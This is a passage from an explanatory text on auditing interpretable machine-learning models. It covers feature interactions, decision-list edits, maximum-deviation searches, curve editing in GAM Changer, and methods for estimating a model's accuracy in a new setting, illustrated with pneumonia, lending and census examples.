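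The training data may contain no such patient, because a blood pressure that low usually comes with a fast pulse. A hospital with many patients on beta-blockers, which slow the pulse, could see more such patients.

Test cases cannot cover every combination of rules. If each of 20 rules either applies or doesn't, there are up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Ten thousand test cases can cover at most 10,000 of them, just under 1%, and usually cover far fewer because many patients match the same combination. This count overstates the problem somewhat, since some combinations are impossible, such as "under 50" with "over 70". But a model with 20 rules is small. The 126 intensive care rules of Gennatas and colleagues allow up to about 8.5 × 10³⁷ combinations.

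An auditor can still compare predicted and observed death rates for pairs of rules, since twenty rules form only 190 pairs. If each rule applies to a tenth of the cases, independently of the others, 10,000 test cases will include about 100 for each pair, 10 for each set of three and one for each set of four. Combinations larger than pairs therefore need another method.

### Features that move together

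Suppose a bank's model predicts who will default on a loan. It measures debt and income in standard deviations from the average. Each unit of debt raises the log odds of default by 3, and each unit of income lowers them by 2. Both directions make sense, so a reviewer approves both weights. At this bank, people who earn more nearly always borrow more too. For a customer one unit above average on both, the log odds rise by 3 − 2 = 1, which raises a 10% risk of default to 23%.

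Then the bank stops recording income, and its software fills in the average, which is zero. The same customer now gets +3 points and a predicted risk of 69%. The predicted risk for a customer one unit below average on both drops from 4% to 0.6%. The weights are the same, but income no longer offsets the weight on debt.

If the two features moved together perfectly, any two weights that add up to 1 would give the same predictions, so the data could not distinguish +3 and −2 from +1 and 0. The penalties used in fitting discourage large opposing weights. The lasso penalises the total size of the weights, which is 5 for +3 and −2 and 1 for +1 and 0. The squared penalty adds up their squares, which gives 13 for +3 and −2 and 0.5 for two weights of 0.5. Opposing weights are therefore most likely in models fitted with little or no penalty. They can be correct, since debt may well raise the risk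 and income lower it. An auditor can test how much the model depends on the balance between the two features by setting one of them to its fill-in value and recalculating the predictions.

### Rules in a fixed order

In a decision list, editing one rule changes which cases reach the rules below it. The invented pneumonia list from earlier first labels patients with more than 40 breaths a minute high-risk. Of the rest, it labels those under age 50 low-risk, then those with a temperature above 40.5°C high-risk, and everyone else low-risk. Suppose a reviewer wants to raise the age limit from 50 to 65. Of the patients aged 50 to 64 who reach the age rule, only 6 in 200, or 3%, died, so the change looks safe.

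But 30 of those 200 patients had a temperature above 40.5°C, and 5 of the 30 died. In the old list, the fever rule labelled all 30 high-risk, but in the new list an earlier rule labels them low-risk before they reach the fever rule.

The fever rule has also changed, although its wording is the same. Suppose it used to cover 60 patients, of whom 15 (25%) died. Now it covers only the 30 who are 65 or over, of whom 10 (33%) died. Anyone who approved it on the old figures needs to review it again. An edit near the top of a long list can change the evidence for every rule below it, so the auditor has to recount them all.

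### One interaction, several readings

Suppose a model adds 1 point to a patient's risk score if the patient takes both drug A and drug B, and nothing otherwise. If A and B each equal 1 when the patient takes that drug and 0 when they don't, the score is A × B. An additive model can divide this product in many ways between a constant, an effect for each drug and a remainder that depends on both.

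| Constant | Effect of A | Effect of B | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 for patients on both drugs |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 for patients on at least one drug |
| −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 for patients on both or neither, −0.25 for patients on one |

A patient gets the same score whichever row is used. But a reviewer would conclude from the top row that drug A is harmless by itself, and from the middle row that drug A alone is as dangerous as both drugs together.

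Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a standard way to choose. The functional ANOVA, named after the statistical analysis of variance, puts as much as possible into the separate effects and counts only what is left as an interaction. For the two drugs, when half the patients take each one, it works like this:

1. Average the score over drug B. Patients who don't take A average 0. Those who do average 0.5, because half of them also take B. The separate effect of A is therefore 0.5.
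2. Subtract that effect, then average over drug A in the same way to get the separate effect of B, which is also 0.5.
3. Repeat until the remainder averages zero for each value of A and each value of B.

The result is the bottom row of the table. In general, if a share *p* of patients take A, a share *q* take B, and the two choices are independent, the split is

AB = pq + q(A − p) + p(B − q) + (A − p)(B − q)

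The number multiplying A, its separate effect, is *q*, the share of patients who take drug B. It is 0.5 when half the patients take B and 0.9 when 90% do. The model and its predictions are the same in both cases, but at 0.9 drug A looks almost as dangerous as the two drugs together. The interaction also looks less important, accounting for a third of the variation in scores when half the patients take each drug, but only 9% when 90% take B and half take A. If the model then moves to a hospital where 10% of patients take B, the separate effect of A falls to 0.1, and a reviewer who approved it at 0.9 would badly misunderstand the model.

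Real models have the same problem. Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. In boosted trees that combined two features at a time, many effects of single features initially pointed in the opposite direction from those in other additive models. Splitting the effects in the standard way made the models much more similar, but the strength of the effects still depended on the data distribution used for the split. In a model of Californian house prices, the map for latitude and longitude initially placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but this peak disappeared after the split.

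Models that fit the single curves before the pairs, as explainable boosting machines do, need less correction. Even so, in a model of intensive care deaths, the curve for blood urea nitrogen changed noticeably after the split, and its shape near a value of 50 depended on the distribution used. Lengerich and colleagues recommend the true distribution of the data, which developers have to estimate. For an audit, the best choice is the distribution in the target setting, if the auditor has records from there, even unlabelled ones. Splitting the model once with the old distribution and once with the new one shows which curves a reviewer needs to reread.

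### Allowing few or no interactions

Developers can avoid the splitting problem by allowing no interactions. Each curve can then be read only one way, apart from its height, which centring fixes. Developers can also allow only a few pairwise interactions and have reviewers check each one.

When developers have compared such models with less restricted ones, the loss in accuracy has often been small. On the pneumonia data, *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.853 for an additive model, compared with 0.850 for boosted trees and 0.845 for a random forest, both of which can combine many features. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a later paper on the same work, describes an additive model with ten two-feature terms, so these figures probably show the effect of allowing few pairs rather than none. At Münster, the AUC was higher without any two-feature terms.

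Leaving out interactions can cause much larger errors when the outcome depends on a combination of features. With half the patients on each drug, the best model without an interaction gives −0.25 points to patients on neither drug, 0.25 to those on one and 0.75 to those on both. Every score is wrong by a quarter of a point, and the patients in danger, those on both drugs, get too low a score. The problem is worse if a drug is harmful when a large patient gets a small dose or a small patient gets a large one. If all four combinations of size and dose are equally common, neither feature has a separate effect, and a model without interactions can't use either one to predict harm.

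Banning interactions also leaves the other problems unsolved. A purely additive model can still add five reassuring signs to one alarming one and rely on a balance between debt and income.

### Searching for the worst combination

A computer can search for harmful combinations directly. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose looking for the case on which a model differs most from a trusted one. They call the size of that difference the maximum deviation:

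max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the model under review and f₀ is the reference model, which might be an established medical score, a small tree that experts have approved, or a model with a long record of use. D measures the difference between their predictions, such as the gap in predicted probability. C is the set of inputs to search, which Wei and colleagues call the certification set. It should include any input the model might receive, however unlikely, such as a body temperature of 27°C. It can also include people absent from the training data, such as women if all the training cases were men. The search doesn't use outcomes, so an auditor can run it before any are available from the target setting.

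For some models, such as decision trees, the computer can find the exact maximum quickly. A decision tree divides all possible cases into groups and gives each group one prediction, so the computer can compare two trees by checking only the pairs of groups that overlap. Comparing a tree with 20 groups to a reference tree with 8 takes at most 160 checks.

For an additive model, the computer takes one group of the reference tree at a time, because the reference prediction is constant within each group. It adds up the highest points of the model's curves within that group, then adds up the lowest points. The total further from the reference prediction gives the largest difference between the two models in that group. With 46 features of 100 possible values each, there are 10⁹² combinations, but the computer only has to check 4,600 points on the curves for each group.

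The shortcut works only if the curves don't affect one another and each feature can vary freely within the search set. It fails if the model has a two-feature term, because the worst age may then depend on whether the patient has cancer. If no feature appears in more than one pair, the computer can still search each pair as if it were a single feature. The more features the pairs share, the larger the groups it has to search together.

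| Model under review | What the method gives |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, or decision list with one condition per rule | Exact maximum against a reference tree |
| Linear or additive model without interactions | Exact maximum against a reference tree, or against another additive model if both are compared on the scale where they add up |
| Tree ensemble or rule ensemble | Upper and lower limits that narrow as the search continues; exact only if it finishes |
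| Neural network | No tailored method yet |

For ensembles, the search looks for sets of rules or tree branches that can all apply to one case. It discards a partial set once even the most extreme remaining branches could not produce a more extreme case than the one already found. Wei and colleagues stopped the search after two hours and used the limits it had reached. Adding trees did not always make the extremes worse. On one data set, the upper limit for a random forest was lower with more trees, perhaps because averaging made the model smoother.

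Another test of the method used American mortgage applications from 2018. It compared the model under review, an explainable boosting machine without interactions, with a reference tree that had eight groups. The boosting machine's estimate of the chance of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments took more than 52% of their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance, but the boosting machine added a large bonus for anyone who had requested preapproval. A reviewer could approve the debt curve and the preapproval bonus separately, and see the conflict only when the search combined them in one applicant.

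The largest differences in the other direction came from a group that the tree gave a 65% chance of approval. Within that group, the new model gave much lower chances to applicants with incomes of at most $28,500 and loans as large as the home's value. Here the new model seems more sensible, which is why Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than a fault in itself.

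On an income data set, the search found an odd dip in one curve for people who had reported investment losses between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an artefact. The search found it without anyone having to inspect the chart, though a reviewer might also have noticed it there.

For linear and additive models on the mortgage data, the largest deviation among the test applicants was smaller than the largest found when the search could also change their features slightly, so test cases alone would have understated the risk. But a wider search may include impossible cases, such as a man whose recorded family role is "wife", and overstate the risk.

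The result also depends on the trusted model used as the reference. If that model has learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients, a new model with the same mistake will not differ from it there. Even with a good reference, the search is more likely to find large effects. The asthma effect in the model that Wang and colleagues edited was only −0.2 points of log odds, which several steeper curves could easily hide. An auditor can find more with this method by searching each important group separately and looking at every feature that contributes to the difference.

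### How hard such questions are for a computer

Some questions about a model are hard for a computer to answer even when it has the complete list of rules. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer four questions about a prediction. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to models made of many trees. The table assumes that every feature is either yes or no.

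| Question about a prediction | One tree | Linear model | Many trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the case that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Do these particular features guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Very hard | Very hard |
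| With these features fixed, how many of the possible cases get a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A question is "easy" if the time needed to answer it grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" if every known method can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially. The "very hard" questions probably couldn't be answered quickly even by a program that could instantly answer the hard yes-or-no ones. These categories rest on the unproven belief that certain problems have no fast solution (the best-known form is that P does not equal NP).

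A computer can reverse a linear model's prediction with the fewest changes by first changing the features that can move the score furthest. Counting how many combinations of features pass the threshold is harder, because 60 yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁸ combinations. But if every weight is a whole number from −10 to 10, there are at most 1,201 possible totals, from −600 to 600. The computer can then go through the features one at a time and keep a count of how many combinations reach each total, which takes about 72,000 steps. Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can therefore make it much easier to audit.

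Bassan and colleagues prove that the questions stay hard to answer for an ensemble of trees even if every tree has a small fixed size, as long as the number of trees can grow. With a small fixed number of trees, all the questions become manageable except finding the smallest set of features, which is hard even for one tree. The work grows roughly as *mᵏ* for *k* trees with *m* end points each. Three trees with ten end points each have at most 1,000 combinations to check, but 100 such trees have up to 10¹⁰⁰. Ensembles of linear models become hard sooner, since two models voting together are enough to make the top two questions in the table hard.

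A rule ensemble belongs with models made of many trees, because each if-then rule can be written as a small tree. A reviewer can read any one of 126 short rules in seconds, but there may be no fast way to establish what the rules guarantee together.

Additive models fall in between. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), the top three questions are easy if each feature has a short, fixed list of values, because a computer can read off the high and low points of every curve. Explainable boosting machines normally meet this condition because they divide continuous features into ranges. Without such ranges, the questions are still easy for smooth curves made from simple polynomials, but hard when a neural network or boosted trees produce each curve. Counting is hard in every case, though rounding helps too when the features have short lists of values.

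Surprisingly, it can be hard for a computer to determine whether a feature ever changes a yes-or-no decision, even when the feature's curve is visible and every feature has only a few possible values. This requires checking whether some combination of the other features' values brings the total close enough to the threshold for this feature to change the decision. Bassan and colleagues leave open how interactions affect these results for additive models.

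The proofs concern the worst case, and programs often solve practical examples much faster. The proofs also don't show how hard a model is for people to understand, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right measure of that. For an auditor, the results mainly help decide which checks to leave to a program, and give a reason to prefer one small tree, or an additive model with ranges and no interactions, when a guarantee about combinations matters.

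### Editing a rule

Once an audit has found a bad rule, the simplest repair is to change that rule and leave the rest of the model alone. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model. Users can delete an effect, draw a straight line between two points, or make part of a curve rise steadily while changing it as little as possible. The tool shows how each edit affects accuracy and keeps a dated list of edits, where users can note their reasons.

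In the pneumonia model, besides resetting the asthma effect, the researchers followed a doctor's advice to replace the jump in risk at 87 with a gradual rise from 81. They also raised the risk for people over 100 to that of slightly younger patients. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 people in the sample. The predictions for two survivors changed from correct to incorrect, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The sample came from the training data, so a small drop was to be expected, and it does not show whether the edit would help or harm patients elsewhere.

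The choice of editing tool also matters. The researchers edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its risk curve wobbled at faster than normal breathing rates. Replacing that part with a straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a flat stretch that the doctor on the team wanted to keep, because breathing rates in that range are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The team instead adjusted the curve so that it never fell as breathing got faster, which preserved most of the flat stretch.

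Experienced users disagree about when to edit. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such applicants had little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a model should not lower people's scores for having no debt. Another participant thought it was more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern than to edit it. The tool records edits, which helps others question them, but it cannot prevent a bad edit.

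### Where the deleted effect can survive

Deleting a feature's effect removes only the part the model assigned to that feature. Suppose the hospital records make asthma look protective by 0.6 in log odds, and nearly everyone with asthma uses an inhaler. The model may assign −0.3 to asthma and −0.3 to inhaler use. If an editor sets the asthma effect to zero, most patients with asthma still get −0.3 from inhaler use.

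If the developers delete the asthma feature from the data and retrain the model, they can lose even that improvement, as Caruana warned. In this example, the effect for inhalers would move towards −0.6, and the model would treat most people with asthma almost exactly as it did before. The same can happen if the developers keep the feature but fix its effect at zero and refit the other curves.

GAM Changer helps users find such features. When a user selects part of a curve, the tool compares the patients in that range with all patients on every other feature and lists the features with the largest differences first. For patients over 100, sex ranked second among the categorical features because most of these patients were women. In the asthma example, inhaler use would appear near the top. The list shows which features are related but not which carry the same misleading effect, so the reviewer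 still has to read their curves and edit them as a group.

An auditor can check this directly by comparing the average score of patients with asthma before and after the edit, and finding which features account for any remaining reduction in risk. Some of that reduction may be legitimate. For example, if asthmatics in the records are younger than other patients, their age alone would justify a lower average score.

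### When removal makes predictions worse

Removing a misleading feature can also lower accuracy. Sometimes the feature contains information that the others lack, as a missing blood test does when it reflects a doctor's impression of the patient. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even when the feature adds no information, if the model has more features than training cases.

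The paper's simplest example has two genuine features, *a* and *b*, and an outcome that is always 2*a* + 2*b*. A misleading feature *s* equals *a* + *kb* for some fixed number *k*. The only training case has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *s* is 1 and the outcome is 2. Many sets of weights fit this case perfectly, and the fitting method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Without *s*, the model gives *a* a weight of 2 and *b* a weight of 0, because *b* never varies in the training data. With *s*, it gives *a* and *s* a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then *a* + *s*, which equals 2*a* + *kb*, so in effect it gives *b* a weight of *k*. The correct weight is 2. If *k* is 2, the model with the misleading feature *s* is exactly right, and removing *s* makes it worse. If *k* is −2, removing *s* halves the error on *b*.

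The training data cannot settle which is better, because the answer depends on a feature that did not vary there. It also depends on the target setting, since an error in the weight of *b* does no harm where *b* is always zero. Khani and Liang prove a general version of this and show that removing the misleading feature is not guaranteed to help, even when the data are balanced so that the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

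Removing one misleading feature can make a model rely more on the others. In one test, a model predicted who was wearing lipstick in photographs of celebrities. After researchers removed hair colour as a feature, the model became more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings.

The mechanism in the small example matters less for many transparent models, because they have far more training cases than features. The pneumonia models had 46 features and 9,847 training patients. If removing a feature from one of them lowers accuracy, it is more likely that the feature carried information, which may or may not hold in the target setting.

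Khani and Liang offer a remedy in which the full model predicts outcomes for unlabelled cases, and a new model without the misleading feature learns from those predictions. In their experiments, the new model was about as accurate as the full one and no longer reacted to changes in the feature. The method suits a feature that merely duplicates others. For the asthma rule it could backfire, because the full model would give low risks to patients with asthma, and the new model could learn to reproduce those risks from inhaler use and wheezing.

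After any retraining, an auditor can repeat the search for the maximum deviation with the old model as the reference. If only the asthma rule was meant to change, the largest differences should be among patients with asthma. Large differences elsewhere mean that the retraining also changed rules the reviewers had already approved.

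## Turning the findings into an estimate of performance elsewhere

After a review, the auditor has a judgement on each rule, but whoever decides whether to use the model in the target setting wants to know how often it will be correct in that setting. In a decision list or a single decision tree, exactly one rule decides each case, so the auditor can work out the model's accuracy from the accuracy of its rules.

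### When one rule decides each case

The formula is

expected accuracy = Σ qₖ aₖ

Here qₖ is the share of cases in the target setting that rule k decides, and aₖ is the share of those cases it gets right.

Suppose a model has three rules that decide 50%, 30% and 20% of the test cases, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 95% respectively. Its test accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 95% = 88%. In the target setting, the rules would decide 40%, 30% and 30% of the cases. The auditor can calculate these shares without knowing any outcomes, because they depend only on the features. If each rule stays as accurate as before, the expected accuracy is 88.5%, which is higher than the test accuracy because the most accurate rule decides a larger share of the cases.

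But suppose the third rule labels patients low-risk, and the auditors judge that it rests on a treatment effect. In the records, 5% of its patients did badly despite hospital care. The clinicians estimate that 30% to 60% would do badly without that care, in which case the rule would be right for only 40% to 70% of them.

| Estimate | Expected accuracy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The test score persists | 88% | Neither the mix of cases nor the accuracy of any rule changes |
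| Reweighted for the new mix | 88.5% | Every rule stays as accurate as it was |
| Reweighted, with the auditors' judgement | 72% to 81% | The third rule is right 40% to 70% of the time, and the other two stay as accurate as they were |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the clinicians' range, which moves the overall estimate by nine points. If the test set has 1,000 cases, the third rule was right for 190 of 200, which gives a Wilson interval of 91% to 97%. That interval would move the overall estimate by only about two points, so a larger test set would hardly help. Outcomes from the target setting would help much more, where it is safe to collect them. If the rule was right for 120 of 200 patients there, its interval would be 53% to 67% and the overall estimate would be 76% to 80%.

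The auditor can also start from a required accuracy and use the formula to work out how often a rule must be right. If the hospital requires at least 80% accuracy, the third rule has to be right for at least two thirds of its patients, since 36% + 24% + 0.3 × 67% is about 80%. Most of the clinicians' range lies below two thirds, so the hospital has good reason to hold back the model even without knowing its exact accuracy.

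Even a sound rule's accuracy can change if the mix of cases it covers changes. Suppose the first rule covers everyone under 50. It is right for 95% of patients under 40 and 85% of those in their forties, and the test set has equal numbers of each. If 80% of the patients it covers in the target setting are in their forties, its accuracy drops from 90% to 87%, and the reweighted estimate drops from 88.5% to 87.3%. If a broad rule's accuracy varies much between groups of cases, auditors should split the rule into those groups before reweighting.

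### When rules overlap

In a rule ensemble or an additive model, many rules contribute to each prediction, so no rule has an accuracy of its own. The auditor can instead simulate what would happen if the suspect effects were different:

1. Collect plausible cases, ideally unlabelled records from the target setting.
2. For each suspect rule, write down a range for its true effect there. The model may subtract 0.6 in log odds for asthma, for example, while the clinicians believe the true effect at home is between 0 and +1.
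3. Draw a value from each range, and calculate every case's risk with those values in place of the learned ones.
4. Draw an outcome for each case from its new risk.
5. Score the unchanged model against these outcomes.
6. Repeat the last three steps a few thousand times and report the spread of the scores.

If a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 5% and the draw for asthma is +0.5, the patient's log odds go up by 1.1 and the simulated risk is 14%. The model still predicts 5%, so across many such patients its score gets worse. The simulation can be used to compute any performance score, including the AUC, which isn't a sum over rules because it compares pairs of patients.

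The cases have to appear about as often as they would in real life. Wei and colleagues search a set of conceivable inputs for a model's largest deviation from a trusted model. That set isn't enough by itself, because it counts a rare combination as much as a common one.

Before changing any of the learned effects, the auditor should run the simulation on the test cases. The simulated score should be close to the real test score. If it is much better, the model is overconfident even on familiar data, and every later estimate will be too high.

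Suspect rules often share a cause, and the simulation has to reflect that. Suppose four rules all depend on how hospitals treat lung disease, and uncertainty about each one alone gives the score a standard deviation of one point. If the program draws the four effects independently, their errors partly cancel and the combined standard deviation is two points. If the effects actually rise and fall together, the correct figure is four points, so drawing them independently would understate the uncertainty by half.

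### Reporting the range

An estimate such as "72% to 81%" is of little use without its assumptions. The reader needs to know where the shares came from, which rules the auditors changed and on whose advice, and which they left alone because nobody questioned them. The auditors should also say how sure they are of the range, because one that they expect to contain the true figure four times in five is very different from one that runs from the worst imaginable case to the best.

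Rules that experts have added need a separate entry. *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (Nair, 2023) describes a method that lets people supply rules, such as rejecting a mortgage above 90% of the home's value. People may add such a rule because conditions are changing, in which case the test data may contain no cases of the kind it is meant for. Nair warns that standard test scores will be incomplete in this situation. Any estimate of the rule's accuracy is then purely a judgement, and the auditor should label it as one.

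### Reweighting cases without reading rules

Other methods also estimate accuracy in the target setting from unlabelled data, and they work on models that people cannot interpret. These methods take much less work than an audit, so anyone proposing an audit should know how accurate their estimates are.

Importance weighting generalises the second row of the table above. It gives each labelled test case a weight, which is high if such cases are more common in the target setting, and then calculates the weighted score:

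estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢ cᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model is right about case i and 0 if it is wrong. In the three-rule example, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5. With many features, there are too many combinations to count, so a program trains a second model to tell target cases from test cases. If that model gives a test case a probability h of coming from the target setting, its weight is h / (1 − h), multiplied by the number of test cases divided by the number of target cases.

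Reweighting the test data to match the target setting assumes that cases with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both. It also requires test cases of every kind that occurs in the target setting, because reweighting cannot make up for a group that is absent.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how the first assumption can fail. Their model predicts which subscribers to a music service will not renew. When they changed the population so that more users were inactive, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. They then simulated a fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. Importance weighting counted these users as truly inactive, and its error rose to 0.16, against 0.09 for assuming no change. Both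 changes lowered recorded activity, and the recorded data alone were not enough to tell them apart.

Their remedy requires knowing what went wrong. They reproduce the fault in the labelled cases, for example by blanking the same fields, and calculate weights only from features the fault did not affect. On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 was 0.026, compared with 0.040 for ordinary importance weighting. The experiments assumed that someone had identified each fault correctly.

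If the new hospital will not record a certain test, an auditor can borrow this idea by deleting the test from the labelled cases, filling the gap as the software would, and measuring the new score. This can be done without guessing anyone's risk. The size of a change in the data appears to be a poor guide to the harm it does. In one week of the subscriber example, a failed link to the user profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment code did the most damage.

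*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) divides each feature, and the model's own prediction, into ten ranges. It then looks for weights for the test cases that give each range the same share of cases as in the target setting while staying as close to equal as possible. This avoids estimating a weight for every combination of features. The paper also proves a result for decision trees that helps to justify the rule-by-rule formula. If the weights match the shares of every group that any allowed tree could form, the estimated error is wrong by no more than λ, the lowest total error that any single tree could achieve on the weighted test cases and the target cases. λ is small when one tree fits both sets of cases well.

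They tested the method on American census data, moving a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 between states and years. Among shifts that raised the model's average error by 0.24 to 0.34, their estimate of the new error was off by 0.055, compared with 0.167 for ordinary importance weighting. The paper notes that if no single model can fit both places, λ is large and no reweighting method can be expected to work. This may be true of a hospital ward and a patient's home.

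### Confidence and agreement

Confidence-based methods use the model's own probabilities. If a model gives a patient a 5% risk and labels the patient low-risk, it should be right 95% of the time for such patients. Averaging this over the n target cases gives an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

The estimate is right only if the model is calibrated in the target setting, meaning that about 5% of the patients predicted to have a 5% risk have the outcome. Several variants try to correct for poor calibration.

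- Thresholded confidence finds a cut-off on the labelled data such that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of target cases above the same cut-off is the estimate.
- Difference of confidence resamples the labelled data many times and fits a line relating changes in average confidence to changes in accuracy. It then applies the line to the target data.
- Weighted calibration first gives the labelled cases importance weights, so that they resemble the target cases. It recalibrates the probabilities on those weighted cases and then averages as above.

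Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) proposed the weighted version and ran the largest comparison in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. They trained models on American census data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated the scores on 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error in standard errors. One standard error is the amount by which a score on 2,000 cases typically varies by luck, about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. If only luck changed the scores, assuming no change would give an average error of about 0.8 standard errors.

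| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the test score persists | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Average confidence, calibrated | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Weighted calibration | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The better methods clearly beat the assumption of no change. But they were tested on the same states one or two years later, and for a model with 80% accuracy, assuming no change would be wrong by only about 1.4 points on average. Białek and colleagues note that the assumption is accurate enough when the true change is within two standard errors. They also say that their method will not work if the relation between features and outcome changes.

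No confidence-based method is best everywhere. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain average confidence with more complex methods on synthetic datasets in which only the mix of cases changed. Average confidence often did better, but the ranking depended heavily on the situation.

Agreement methods train several models on the same data and compare their predictions for the target cases. In the simplest version, the share of cases on which two models disagree is the estimate of each model's error rate. If they disagree on 20% of the target cases, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Two models that both learned the asthma rule will agree about patients with asthma, so the method will count their shared mistakes as correct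 predictions.

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports that this kind of estimate and thresholded confidence can both fail for neural networks that classify connected items. On two real datasets in which neighbouring items often belong to different classes, both methods could overestimate accuracy by a wide margin. The paper suggests that connections between items make accuracy harder to estimate than it is for separate cases, so the methods may do better on ordinary patient records.

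### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma would die in hospital and 200 at home. The patients' features are the same in both settings, so every importance weight is 1, and the model's confidence and its agreement with other models don't change. Methods that rely on these measures would therefore give the same estimate for both settings. Average confidence, for example, would put the model's accuracy for asthmatic patients at home at 95%, when it would be 80%. Of the methods discussed here, only an audit can account for the difference, because it can draw on clinicians' knowledge that is not in the data.

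An audit can also be done before there are any records from the target setting, which reweighting requires. For example, an auditor can ask what will happen to a rule when a hospital changes its admission policy next year.

| Change in the target setting | Methods using unlabelled data | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of familiar cases | Usually estimate the effect well | Helps little unless someone supplies the new mix |
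| Different treatment of a group | Miss it if the features stay the same | Can foresee it if a reviewer knows both places |
| Planned change in how staff record a feature | May misread it as a change in the patients | Can foresee it and test it on labelled cases |
| Sudden fault in the data feed | May misread it in the same way | Cannot say when it will happen |
| Different definition of the outcome | Miss it | Misses it if the reviewers look only at the rules |
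| A new cause of the outcome that nobody records | Miss it unless it also changes the features | Misses it |

Reviewers can approve every rule in a model and still misjudge how it will perform elsewhere if the outcome is recorded differently there, because that difference doesn't appear in any rule. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested boosted trees on an external survey, and the AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717. One of several possible reasons the paper lists is that the two sources identified diabetes differently, one by laboratory tests and the other by asking people.

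The other methods also fail when changes are unexplained. In Leest and colleagues' subscriber example, the model's performance fell sharply in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Their estimate did not show the fall, although it accounted for every simulated fault, and they could not establish the cause.

### Do transparent models hold up better?

A transparent model may lose more or less accuracy in a new setting than an opaque one, whose workings nobody can read. A transparent model usually has less room to fit chance patterns, and its simple shape may carry over to unfamiliar cases. But a simple model may also rely heavily on a few features, and if one of them is a proxy, the model has little else to compensate for it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows in theory that requiring a readable model can help or hurt ordinary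 accuracy, depending on the problem.

The best direct test on tabular data is in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), which compared an additive model made of smooth curves with LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. For each dataset, a search program found a connected region that a simple model predicted badly when trained on the other cases. The additive model and LightGBM were then trained on the cases outside that region and tested on those inside it. The measure was R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, which falls below zero when a model does worse than always guessing the average.

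Both models lost accuracy on all 22 datasets in the final comparison, but the additive model lost less on 18 of them. On average, its R² fell by 0.247 less, with an interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, account for well over half of that average. Without them, the average would be about 0.10, and the median over all 22 is 0.12. That is still a real advantage, and 18 out of 22 is unlikely to be due to chance.

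It is less clear that readability caused this result. The additive model's curves are smooth, so they can continue a trend across a gap in the data, while boosted trees predict in steps. An explainable boosting machine is just as readable but has stepped curves, so it might not do as well. The smooth model was also not very easy to read, because it had a term for every pair of features, or 190 maps for a dataset with 20 features. A version without these pair terms did worse.

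The test covered only numerical features and outcomes, and only gaps in the range of familiar cases, where the relation between features and outcome stays the same. Dimitriadis and colleagues deliberately left out the broken correlations that an audit mainly looks for, such as the asthma rule. They also dropped 13 datasets on which neither model predicted the missing region better than the average would, so the comparison excludes the hardest cases.

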